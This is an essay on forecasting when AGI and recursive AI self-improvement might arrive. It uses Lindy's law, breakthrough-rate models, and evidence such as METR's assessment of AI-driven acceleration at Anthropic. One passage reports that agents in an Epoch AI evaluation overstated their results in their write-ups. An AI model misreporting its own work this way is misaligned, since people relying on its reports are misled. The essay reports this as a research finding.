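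Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's premise is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means things we don't yet know, we can't know them now, but that doesn't show how much of what people will know in 2040 is unknown today. The article also mentions a common reply to Popper, that some people foresaw television at the start of the 20th century without knowing how to build one. Popper accepted that economists can sometimes predict what will happen under stated conditions. His argument therefore rules out describing the missing idea in detail, but not estimating when someone will have it. Similarly, an insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones.

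Popper also distinguished scientific laws, which hold everywhere, from trends, which can stop or reverse when the conditions behind them change (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*). This is a bigger problem for such estimates, because "one breakthrough every eight years" is a trend. It depends on how many people are looking, where they look and how hard the remaining ideas are to find, and at least the first two have changed enormously in AI since 2010.

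### Atomic energy in 1933

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, said in a speech that experiments had shown the hope of releasing the atom's energy to be "moonshine", according to the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933). The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in London and soon afterwards thought of the nuclear chain reaction. If an element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each could set off another reaction, and the process would grow. Nine years after the speech, Enrico Fermi demonstrated the first self-sustaining reactor, as Wattenberg (1993) recounts in *The Birth of the Nuclear Age*.

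Szilard didn't know how to release atomic energy either, though people often tell this story as one of a blind expert and a visionary. On the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, the historian Alex Wellerstein goes through the patent Szilard filed in 1934. It doesn't include fission, which nobody had discovered yet. It relies partly on hypothetical particles made of several neutrons stuck together, and one of its proposed reactions would have absorbed energy instead of releasing it. Szilard had no evidence that any element behaved the way he needed. Wellerstein concludes that it would have been reasonable to dismiss the patent at the time. But once physicists discovered fission, Szilard was unusually well prepared to see what it made possible.

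Accounts of Rutherford's wording differ. In one, he was talking only about the methods and knowledge of the day, and he was right that they weren't enough. In another, he thought people were unlikely ever to control atomic energy for commercial use. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, and sceptics of near-term AGI would make the same mistake if they inferred from "current methods can't do it" that AGI is a long way off.

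Fermi was more careful. When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked him about chain reactions on Szilard's behalf, he answered "Nuts!" and then explained that he meant a remote possibility, about 10% (If Anyone Builds It's *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*). Fermi's later success doesn't show that 10% was wrong, since events with a 10% chance sometimes happen. An accurate date can also be luck. In a novel written in 1913, H. G. Wells dated the discovery of artificial radioactivity to 1933, almost exactly when it happened.

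We remember this case because the wait was so short. Physicists have been trying to build a practical fusion power station since the 1950s and still haven't done it. Szilard's story shows that a missing discovery can arrive within a few years, but not how often that happens.

### Alexander's estimate

In May 2026, Scott Alexander proposed in Astral Codex Ten a way to estimate when the next AI paradigm will arrive without knowing what it will be. He was answering people who say that AGI needs a new paradigm and is therefore too far off to worry about. His method is to find the last advance as big as the one AGI would need, then apply Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that the expected wait for something equals the time already passed without it. This gives an expected wait of nine years if AGI needs an advance as big as the transformer, which came nine years earlier, and sixteen years if it needs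 one as big as deep learning.

In its exact form, Lindy's law gives the chance of waiting more than $t$ further years as

$$P(\text{wait} > t) = \frac{a}{a+t}$$

where $a$ is the number of years since the last advance. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows how this can follow from a constant but unknown rate of discovery. If breakthroughs arrive at a rate of $k$ per year, the chance of none in $t$ years is $e^{-kt}$. Suppose we know only that $k$ lies somewhere between zero and a maximum $K$, with every value equally likely. Averaging over those values gives

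$$S(t) = \frac{1}{K}\int_0^K e^{-kt}\,dk = \frac{1-e^{-Kt}}{Kt} \approx \frac{1}{Kt}$$

once $Kt$ is large. After $a$ years without a breakthrough, the chance of at least $t$ more is $S(a+t)/S(a)$, which is $a/(a+t)$. The rate of discovery itself never changes. The expected wait grows only because each year without a breakthrough is evidence that the rate is low.

The median wait is $a$, and the quartiles are $a/3$ and $3a$:

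| Size of advance needed | Years since the last one | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The transformer | 9 | 2029 | 2035 | 2053 |
| Deep learning | 16 | 2031 | 2042 | 2074 |

Alexander emphasises the early dates. Even someone who thinks AGI needs an advance as big as deep learning should give that advance a 25% chance of arriving within about five years, which is roughly when people who think language models are enough expect AGI. This is a good answer to the claim that AGI is remote because it needs a new paradigm. But the same formula gives a 25% chance that the advance won't come until after 2074. Alexander treats Lindy's law as an upper bound on the wait because he expects faster progress than it implies, so his case against the late dates depends on his other arguments.

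The median date given by Lindy's law also moves two years later for each year without a breakthrough. If nobody has found a successor to the transformer by 2030, the last advance will be 13 years old and the median will have moved from 2035 to 2043. Someone who used the formula honestly might therefore seem to keep postponing their forecast.

### When Lindy's law applies

In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander defends Lindy's law as the default for people who know nothing else. Under this law, the remaining wait for an event is as likely as not to be longer than the time already passed. Suppose all you know about a geyser is when it last erupted. If that was ten minutes ago, it probably erupts often, so you might well see it erupt within the hour. If it was 100,000 years ago, an eruption in the next hour would be an astonishing coincidence. The astrophysicist J. Richard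 Gott reached the same formula by assuming that you aren't observing at a special time, so you are as likely to be in the first half of the wait as in the second.

Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, argues that Gott's reasoning works only for someone who doesn't know how long the wait has lasted. Once you know that, your forecast should depend on what you believed beforehand about waits of this kind. For example, Lindy's law would give an 80-year-old an even chance of reaching 160, but we know too much about human lifespans to believe it.

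Caves also gives a baseball example. In 1996 the Chicago White Sox hadn't won the World Series since 1917, and Gott's rule gave them a 10% chance of winning by 2005. Assuming instead that every team was equally likely to win each year gave 26%. The White Sox did win in 2005. One result proves little, but the second estimate was better founded because it used information about how the competition works.

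Caves would use Lindy's law only when a phenomenon has "no identifiable time scales". Ord thinks it can be a good starting point when you have little information, and perhaps the best estimate if you know only how much time has passed. We know a bit more than that about AI, including when earlier breakthroughs happened and how quickly the field has grown. So the law is a reasonable place to start, but a forecaster should be willing to move a long way from it.

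### What counts as a breakthrough

Alexander's calculation uses only the most recent advance of each size. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, show how to use several. If the first event happened $T$ years ago and there have been $n$ completed gaps between events since then, the chance of no further event for $t$ years is

$$P(\text{wait} > t) = \left(\frac{T}{T+t}\right)^{n}$$

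With only one past event there is no completed gap, so Sevilla and Erdil set $n = 1$, which gives Lindy's law. They try the method on earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more in Chile. As of 2022, it gave a 52% chance of another by 2030 using only the last earthquake, 62% using the last three and 56% using the last fourteen.

The answers for Chile are close together partly because seismologists agree on what a magnitude-8 earthquake is. Ideas have no such scale. The table applies the formula to different parts of Alexander's list of six landmarks, which runs from neural networks (dated here to 1955) to reasoning models in 2024. It shows the median year for the next breakthrough:

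| Smallest advance that counts | Using only the last one | Using all since 2010 | Using all since the 1950s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | 2028 | 2030 | 2037 |
| The transformer | 2035 | 2042 | 2044 |
| Deep learning | 2042 | 2042 | 2055 |

Sevilla and Erdil also recommend a more aggressive version that adds one imaginary event, which would bring the latest date forward from 2055 to 2044. But the choice of which events to count affects the dates more than the formula does.

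The late dates come mostly from the 43-year gap between many-layered networks and deep learning. Whether to include that gap depends on why it was so long. The gap is weak evidence about today if researchers in the 1970s and 1980s mainly lacked fast computers and data, but some of the best evidence we have if good ideas about learning are rare. It also affects Alexander's main point, because counting every advance as large as deep learning moves the date by which the next one has a 25% chance of arriving from 2031 to about 2037.

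*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* suggests choosing several plausible start times and averaging the results. If we weight Alexander's nine-year and sixteen-year curves equally, the median wait is $\sqrt{9 \times 16} = 12$ years, so the median date is 2038. This is a fair summary for someone who can't decide between the two curves, but it doesn't help decide which advances belong on the list.

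### If AGI needs several breakthroughs

So far, these estimates are for one breakthrough. If several must come one after another, we can use Benson-Tilsen's waiting-time model with a constant rate. Alexander's list supports at least two rates. Deep learning and the transformer make two large advances in sixteen years, or one every eight. Adding chatbots and reasoning models makes four, or one every four. Starting from the end of 2026, the median dates are:

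| Breakthroughs needed | One every eight years | One every four years |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2032 | 2029 |
| Two | 2040 | 2033 |
| Three | 2048 | 2037 |

A forecaster must count the same kinds of advances when estimating how often they occur and how many more AGI needs. Someone who includes small advances in the rate should expect AGI to need more of them. If two advances like reasoning models are worth one like the transformer, counting small advances and counting only large ones give nearly the same date, with forecasts of 2033 and 2032. Using the faster rate of small advances but assuming that one more will be enough gives 2029, which is too early. The opposite mistake, using the slower rate of large advances to predict when three small ones will have arrived, gives 2048.

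The constant-rate model also understates the uncertainty. If one breakthrough is needed and breakthroughs come once every eight years on average, the model gives a 75% chance that it arrives by 2038. Lindy's law doesn't reach 75% for an advance as big as the transformer until 2053, because it allows for a much lower true rate. Two or four past advances are too few to estimate the rate precisely, so the wider range is more believable.

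### If current methods might be enough

AGI may not need a breakthrough at all, and a forecaster who is unsure can combine the two possibilities. Let $p$ be the chance that current methods are enough. As an illustration, suppose that if they are, AGI arrives at a time spread evenly over the eight years from the start of 2027 to the start of 2035. If they aren't, AGI arrives as soon as someone makes an advance as big as deep learning. With $t$ measured in years from 2026,

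$$F(t) = p\,U(t) + (1-p)\,\frac{t}{16+t}$$

where $U(t)$ rises steadily from 0 in 2027 to 1 in 2035.

| Chance that current methods are enough | 25% chance of AGI by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2031 | 2039 | 2068 |
| 20% | 2030 | 2036 | 2061 |
| 40% | 2030 | 2033 | 2048 |

Raising $p$ from 10% to 40% makes the median about six years earlier, even though the forecaster still thinks current methods probably aren't enough. It moves the late quartile by twenty years but the early quartile by only about one. Two people could therefore disagree strongly about whether language models can become AGI and still roughly agree on the chance of AGI by 2030. Similarly, someone whose median is in the late 2030s could think a breakthrough is almost certainly necessary, or could give current methods a modest chance of success.

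The passing of time will provide evidence about $p$ only slowly. If a forecaster starts at 40% and AGI hasn't arrived by the start of 2031, the chance that current methods are enough falls only to about 30%. A close look at what AI still can't do would probably be more informative than the date.

### Do more researchers make up for harder problems?

One objection to Alexander's estimate is that researchers find the easiest ideas first, so each paradigm should take longer to find than the last. He replies that fields also attract more researchers over time, and that in practice the two effects roughly cancel. He adds that the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented pace, so he expects breakthroughs to come faster than Lindy's law suggests, even before AI speeds up discovery.

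He gives no data for this. The gaps on his own list shrink from 43 years to seven, five and two, but that may only be because people remember small recent steps better than small old ones. A list written in 2060 might leave out chatbots. If only deep learning and the transformer belong on the list, the one recent gap is seven years, and nine years have already passed since the transformer.

Ord's mathematics shows how much depends on this claim. Suppose the rate of discovery changes with time as $k t^{\beta}$, where $k$ is unknown and $\beta$ is positive if discovery is speeding up. Over long waits, Lindy's law then becomes

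$$P(\text{wait} > t) = \left(\frac{a}{a+t}\right)^{\beta+1}$$

For an advance as big as deep learning, the median arrival year is 2042 if the rate is constant ($\beta = 0$). If the rate has grown in proportion to the time since 2010 ($\beta = 1$), the median is about 2033. If problems are getting harder faster than the field is growing, so that the rate falls in inverse proportion to the square root of that time ($\beta = -1/2$), the median is 2074. Lindy's law gives an upper bound on the median wait only if the field grows at least as fast as the problems get harder.

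More researchers also don't help much if they all work on the same thing. François Chollet, a co-founder of the ARC Prize for progress towards AGI, has said that OpenAI set AGI back by five to ten years because money for language models came at the expense of other approaches, as Afifi-Sabet reports in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. Some of Alexander's readers don't expect companies to put full effort into finding a new paradigm until scaling stops working. One of them adds that companies are probably already pursuing every available avenue, and gives Ilya Sutskever's company as an example.

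Chollet's objection weakens Alexander's claim but doesn't refute it. Even a small share of today's AI researchers may outnumber the people who worked on neural networks before 2010. But the total number of AI researchers greatly overstates how many are looking for the next paradigm, so it can't support a confident claim that discovery is speeding up.

### How long would a discovery take to matter?

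A new idea can take years to produce a powerful system. The transformer came five years before ChatGPT, but Alexander argues that companies spent most of that time scaling up and won't have to do so again. If someone invents a new paradigm in 2030, a leading company could soon use its existing data centres to train a model the size of a human brain.

This is probably the strongest of his additional claims. Deep learning came long after many-layered networks at least partly because it needed more computing power, which companies now have in abundance. According to *Что будет после AGI*, the effective computing power available for AI has grown at least tenfold a year for a decade. Better training algorithms account for a factor of three to six each year, and some of these improvements may work only for today's kind of model. Even if a new paradigm could use none of them, it would still benefit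 from growth in chips and spending of roughly 1.7 to 3.3 times a year ($10/6$ to $10/3$).

Factors other than computing power could also cause delay. A system that learned mainly by acting in the world might need months or years of real experience, which more chips couldn't speed up. A company would also have to be willing to risk an enormous training run on a method that hadn't yet beaten its current one.

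Suppose we add five years between discovery and AGI to the earlier illustration. For someone who gives current methods a 10% chance, the median moves from 2039 to 2044. At 40%, it moves only from 2033 to 2035. The people most sceptical of language models therefore have the most reason to care whether Alexander is right about the delay.

### Does a new paradigm start where the old one stops?

Alexander's boldest claim is that forecasters can mostly ignore paradigms and extrapolate from current progress. He argues that new paradigms have tended to take over when more computing no longer improved the old one's results. Companies have little reason to risk an alternative while language models keep improving. If progress stalls, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try the proposals they already have, and then progress to resume where it left off.

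Reasoning models are a recent example of something like this. They gave companies a new way to use more computing power when making models larger was becoming expensive. But they were a much smaller change than LeCun or Marcus think AGI needs.

Alexander's post on sigmoids (S-shaped curves, which rise quickly and then level off) contains a counterexample. Aircraft speed records rose through several generations of technology, including propellers and turbojets, with each new one taking over when the previous one reached its limits. The final one, the ramjet, reached its limit at about 3,500 kilometres per hour, and nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor. AI companies have far stronger incentives than aircraft makers did, so they are unlikely to stop for lack of interest. But if progress stalls, their money will restart it within months only if the right proposal already exists. In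 1936 a government that wanted atomic energy could have funded every published idea and still not had a reactor, because nobody had yet recognised fission.

Lindy's law itself gives some reason for doubt. In the same post, Alexander applies it to scaling, which he dates from 2019, and gets a median of seven more years of progress. If we treat the end of scaling and the arrival of a new paradigm as independent events that each follow Lindy's law, scaling has about a 54% chance of stalling before anyone finds an advance as big as the transformer, and about a 63% chance of stalling before anyone finds one as big as deep learning. Alexander would reply that the events aren't independent, because a stall would make companies search much harder. That is reasonable, but nobody knows how much sooner a harder search would find such an advance.

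The claim is therefore plausible if AGI needs a modest change, such as a working method of continual learning that companies can add to existing models, but much weaker if AGI needs something as new as deep learning was. A stall in progress would test the claim. If progress resumed within a year, current trends would be a good guide to AGI even for people who think language models can't reach it. If several years passed with little improvement, forecasters would have to fall back on the wide ranges that Lindy's law provides, and their median dates would get later every year.

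## Could AI find the missing breakthroughs itself?

AI already speeds up AI research, and at one leading company it may have helped to double the pace of progress. But most of the evidence comes from engineering and tasks with a clear score. When researchers have asked AI to invent a new method or answer an open-ended question, it has done badly. Estimates of when AI could threaten humanity's survival depend heavily on whether it improves at this, because the historical rate of breakthroughs only shows how fast people find them.

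Suppose a forecaster expects knowledge-work AGI in 2030 and thinks human researchers would then need another fifteen years to make the discovery AI would need to threaten humanity's survival. If AI can do that research ten times as fast, the gap shrinks to eighteen months, even if the forecaster is right that a new paradigm has to come first. But if AI can do all the laboratory work and still can't come up with the necessary idea, most of the gap remains.

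### When does the loop sustain itself?

Recursive self-improvement, the loop in which AI speeds up AI research, has existed in a weak form since programmers at AI companies began using AI to write code. People disagree about how strong it can get, because research also gets harder as the easy ideas run out.

Suppose that making AI 1% better raises a company's research capacity by $c$%. It also makes the next improvement harder to find, so capacity has to rise by $d$% just to keep up the old pace. With human staff and computing power held fixed, progress speeds up if $c > d$ and slows down if $c < d$. If $T_n$ is the time that the $n$th doubling of AI's capability takes, then

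$$T_{n+1} = 2^{\,d-c}\; T_n$$

Suppose $d = 1$ and the first doubling takes six months. If $c = 1.5$, the second doubling takes about four months, the third takes three, and the first ten take about 20 months in total. If $c = 0.5$, the second takes eight and a half months, the third takes a year, and the first ten take about 37 years in total.

A loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still help a lot. If the company goes on adding people and computers at its usual rate, a loop with $c < d$ multiplies the long-run pace of progress by

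$$\frac{1}{1 - c/d}$$

so $c/d = 0.5$ is enough to double it. A company could therefore find that AI had doubled its pace and still be only halfway to a loop that runs by itself.

$c$ and $d$ may not stay constant, either. The LessWrong post *the low hanging fruit of ai self improvement* describes the loop as a series of overlapping S-curves, one for each kind of work that AI can take over. Progress is quick while AI is taking over a kind of work, such as writing code for experiments, and slows once little of that work is left. A lull might then follow, unless AI has already started on the next kind of work.

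### Inside Anthropic

The best outside evidence on the loop's strength comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and saw internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models.

METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on "well-specified tasks" about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as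 fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The evidence for a lasting speedup depends heavily on unreleased models. Mowshowitz grants that, from public models alone, you could argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change in the rate.

The estimate depends on the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative analyses, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. OpenAI's own figures show much less acceleration. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models have gained 16.4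 index points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 a year for leading models since late 2024. That is 17% faster, but the two periods overlap, so the comparison probably understates the change.

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models didn't cause the acceleration at Anthropic. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but that other causes probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that new staff, new data or a research advance may have started the speed-up but can't explain why it has lasted.

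Outsiders can't check the 80%. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative because it didn't want other AI developers to see it. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions make the work harder to check, in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The public has only METR's judgment to rely on, though one reason to trust it is that METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses.

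In informal polls, Anthropic's staff gave a much larger figure, saying on average that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR called the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because speeding up individuals isn't the same as speeding up a company.

Still, some such number follows if AI really has doubled the pace of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the doubling. A model's capability depends on training compute and on software, meaning better algorithms and designs. If only software progress has accelerated, it must be going two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Software progress in turn needs both researchers' labour $L$ and computing power $C$ for experiments. If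 the two matter equally,

$$\text{software progress} \propto L^{1/2}\, C^{1/2}$$

then with $C$ unchanged, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the increase has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra's guess for today is about ten times.

This is hard to reconcile with what forecasters believed shortly before. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo thought AI was making programmers about twice as fast and that the gain over unaided work was doubling every five months. At that rate, a speedup of 2 times would have taken 16 months to reach 10 times. Either the earlier estimates were far too low, the newest internal models are a very large improvement, or something besides AI labour explains part of the doubling.

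Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, suggests that part of the speedup might come from growth in research compute. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but companies also use computing power to test ideas. A company whose researchers had become much faster would have a strong incentive to give them more of it, since their ideas would otherwise have to wait to be tested. Tadepalli gives labour a weight of 0.55 and research compute 0.45. If both grew by the same factor, labour would account for 55% of their combined effect, measured in logarithms, which would reduce METR's 80% to 44%. Tadepalli also puts AI's share at under half. The argument rests on Anthropic's incentives, and Anthropic could test it by publishing how its research compute has grown.

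If Tadepalli is right, the loop is weaker than it looks, because AI can immediately add researchers by running more copies of itself but needs factories to make more chips.

### From a doubled pace to a forecast for 2027

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project published a new forecast with much earlier dates. In August, the median forecasts for an Automated Coder, which only has to replace software engineers, were January 2030 for Eli Lifland, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and November 2027 for Kokotajlo. By 10 November, all three expected a Superhuman AI Researcher, a harder milestone, sometime in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows progress. Lifland and colleagues call METR's report the biggest single reason for the change.

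They first converted METR's estimates into an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times, which is roughly 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale ($2^{0.8} \approx 1.74$). They then asked what several simple extrapolations and their full model implied:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of progress until AI has enough research taste | July or September 2027 |
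| Extend the rise in how much each index point speeds up software research | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Full model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-times speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The dates are close together, but the methods aren't independent. All of them rely on information from Anthropic, much of it from surveys of its staff or from METR's guess about what caused the acceleration. If those sources overstate what AI contributes, every date in the table is too early.

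The full model simulates AI progress many times, with different values for the quantities that the forecasters are unsure about. It measures progress in "effective compute", which combines computing power with software improvements. More effective compute gives AI greater skill at coding and at choosing research, and those skills speed up the search for further software improvements. Lifland and colleagues use their extrapolations from time horizons, revenue and programmers' speed to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. A simpler version of the last method starts from Kokotajlo's August estimates and takes 20 times as the speed-up at which a company could do without human programmers. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, so the wait is

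$$5 \times \log_2 19 \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

which gives May 2028. In August they also changed the full model so that a software improvement takes effect only after a company has trained a model with it. This makes a very sudden takeoff less likely.

To account for METR's report, the forecasters left the model unchanged and discarded the simulations that didn't match a 1.7-times speed-up, leaving few. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three, the model had put the chance of so large a speed-up by November 2026 at less than 4%. Such a low probability for something that seems to have happened could mean that the remaining simulations have the right settings, or that the model is wrong in a way no setting can fix. The forecasters looked for the fault but reached no firm conclusion. When they instead kept only simulations in which AI's contribution in May was just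 1.2 times, the dates were later.

In the typical surviving simulation, AI's research taste in September 2026 already matched that of a median researcher at an AI company. People can check whether that was true. If AI was much worse at choosing what to work on, it must have produced the speed-up in some other way, such as by doing a lot of engineering very fast. February 2027 would then be too early, because AI would still lack the hardest part of a Superhuman AI Researcher.

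### Is the loop strong enough to run away?

In September 2026, two months before METR's report, Ramez Naam estimated that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If we measure its strength by $c/d$, this puts the ratio between 0.1 and 0.2, and AI would raise the long-run pace of progress by only 11% to 25%. A lasting speed-up of 1.7 times would imply a ratio of about 0.4, at least twice Naam's estimate but less than half of what a self-sustaining loop needs. But the pace may not have settled. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that AI's contribution had grown over time, so the ratio could be rising.

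Naam's main evidence is how little AI does without help. Even on tasks that would take a person under 15 minutes, OpenAI's agents succeeded by themselves only 86% of the time, and fully automated research would require completing a great many such tasks in sequence. Anthropic published a chart in which AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of research and development tasks but completes none of them autonomously. Naam expects that AI will eventually improve itself without people, but he doubts that this would accelerate to superintelligence "without a major conceptual breakthrough", so in his view people can't count on self-improvement to deliver that breakthrough.

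The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas look at cost instead. According to Noahpinion's summary of their work, AI progress has sped up, but companies have spent more on research for each unit of progress. They also fit an economic model of self-improvement and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. In the notation above, their evidence concerns $d$. Rising costs mean that a large increase in research capacity can produce a much smaller increase in progress. But they don't by themselves prove that the loop must die out, since companies may be spending more because AI has made research more profitable, or because they are buying progress faster than is efficient to beat a competitor.

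Tom Davidson, who has modelled such an intelligence explosion, splits the loop into three stages in *Updates from METR report* (2026): how much research labour a more capable AI provides, how much that labour adds to total research effort when computing power is fixed, and how much that effort adds to AI's capability. He thinks METR's findings show that the first stage is much stronger than he had believed. He changed his mind less about the second, since a shortage of computing power could still hold research back later, and only a little about the third. He now expects AI to automate AI research considerably sooner, but thinks progress might or might not keep accelerating after that. Even if it didn't, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast.

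Davidson treats the doubled pace at Anthropic as evidence against the strongest claims about computing bottlenecks, because he thinks labour grew faster while computing power didn't. If Tadepalli is right that research compute grew along with labour, the doubling is weak evidence of what extra labour can achieve alone. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it learned more and isn't confident in the result.

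A bottleneck need not involve chips. If AI speeds up a share $p$ of the work by a factor of $k$, and the rest goes at the old pace, Amdahl's law gives the overall speed-up as

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/k}$$

With $p$ = 80% and $k$ = 100, research goes 4.8 times as fast. The remaining fifth of the work then takes nearly all the time, so making AI even faster at the other four-fifths would barely speed up research.

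Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, think both sides rely on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve them. A simple experiment would give similar research teams different amounts of computing power and compare their progress. Only AI companies have the resources to do this at the scale that matters.

### Faster engineering and new ideas

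A runaway loop in which AI improves AI through engineering alone would produce much better versions of today's AI. Whether AI could also find a new paradigm depends on which kinds of research it can do, and the evidence of its ability is much stronger for some kinds than for others.

AI is clearly good at improving things that can be measured. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave participants eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning models run faster, and randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a 1.8 times speed-up between two models released the same year. But METR chose the participants' goal, which was to reduce a single number, the program's running time.

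Andrej Karpathy got similar results when he let agents tune a small model's training by themselves. The LessWrong post *an apple picking model for ai r and d* quotes him as saying that all the improvements were real but none was groundbreaking research "(yet)". The agents adjusted constants in the training algorithm and added a scaling factor in one part of the network. One helpful change was a different random seed, which is closer to luck than insight. He found the agents hesitant when he asked for open-ended ideas.

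Epoch AI tested whether models could do something more inventive. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe an evaluation built around Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a training method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The method was published too recently for the tested models to have seen it. The agents had to find their own method that improved training as much, and they ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Their best attempts achieved only 15% of the human method's gain, and their write-ups overstated the results.

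This is one method, and Epoch chose it because it worked. A typical human researcher with the same budget might also have fallen well short. But the agents fell short even though they could measure how well each attempt did, which counts against the idea that a clear score is all AI needs. Overstated write-ups would also be a serious problem for an automated laboratory, where each project builds on reports from the last.

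Agents did worse when they had no score to aim at. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days and thousands of dollars to answer the main questions from two unpublished AI papers. The papers' original authors reviewed the results and rejected both. They found some of the agents' proposed directions impressive, but the agents had quickly dropped them based on poor or synthetic data. By the end of the first day, the agents had given up their most ambitious goals, and they never fundamentally changed course afterwards. When automated reviews turned up real problems, the agents added caveats to their findings instead of trying something else. Both left more than half of their budget for AI use unspent.

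Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the question. The team disagrees about whether the agents lacked creativity or got stuck on an early idea. One reader pointed out that the software around the model controls when to stop exploring and how to use the budget, among other things, so better software might fix some of these faults without a better model. Poor judgment about which results to believe would be harder to fix that way.

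Both studies used older models than the companies now have internally, and people who work with newer ones give mixed accounts. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, OpenAI asked its researchers where the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had come from, and they said mostly from people. Researchers working on safety and the later stages of training credited people with all of them. Some working on the first stage of training had developed ideas jointly with OpenAI's coding agent, and one said it had suggested important ones. Another thought he was still better than AI at judging which ideas deserve attention, but wasn't at all sure this would last.

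In 2025 Dwarkesh Patel gave even odds that people would find a way for AI to learn on the job by 2032. By late 2026, in an essay that Noahpinion quotes, he was arguing that AI research resembles the mathematics at which AI has become superhuman. He says both reward persistence and connecting ideas from neighbouring fields, and in both AI can check its answers and practise thousands of times. In 2023 a model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and three years later one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. If AI gets better at AI research as quickly, there may be little warning. Patel estimates that each automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person, because AI already works about ten times as fast and doesn't stop at night or at weekends.

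The comparison is a good reason not to put much weight on AI's failures in mid-2026, since sceptics could have drawn up an equally discouraging list for mathematics in 2023. But checking an idea takes much more time and computing power in AI research. A computer can check most proofs quickly, whereas testing a training method means training a model with it, and a method that helps a small model may not help a large one. A researcher who thinks 50 times as fast will spend much of the week waiting for experiments. The analogy also fits some discoveries better than others. Patel has in mind the many overlooked results that someone could reach by combining known ideas. AI may well find continual learning if it is one of these, but if it needs a concept that nobody has formed yet, even the mathematical results of 2026 leave it unclear whether AI can supply one.

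Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, makes about the same distinction. In his newsletter, Import AI, he is very confident that AI will keep making huge improvements in engineering, but says there is little evidence that it can contribute the rare insights that change a paradigm. Nobody has tested this directly, and it would be hard to do. Epoch could hide a training method from its models because people publish new ones all the time, but new paradigms are so rare that there is hardly ever one to use in a similar test.

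Even if AI can do the engineering but can't come up with the key insight, it would still help people reach a breakthrough sooner. Suppose people would need eight years to find a new paradigm, and half of that time would go to building and running experiments. If AI did that half ten times as fast, the search would take about four and a half years. AI would save less time if companies used the faster engineering mainly to improve the models they already sell, and more if easier experiments let people try ideas they would once have dismissed as too much work.

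## How accurate have AI forecasts been?

Since early 2025, most forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would improve, especially in mathematics. But they were right that it wouldn't yet have large effects on employment or economic growth, and some company leaders were far too optimistic. This record is useful for judging forecasts of knowledge-work AGI because it covers benchmarks, revenue and coding. It is much less useful for judging forecasts of a new paradigm or of existential danger, because hardly any of those can be checked yet.

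### Eighteen months of predictions

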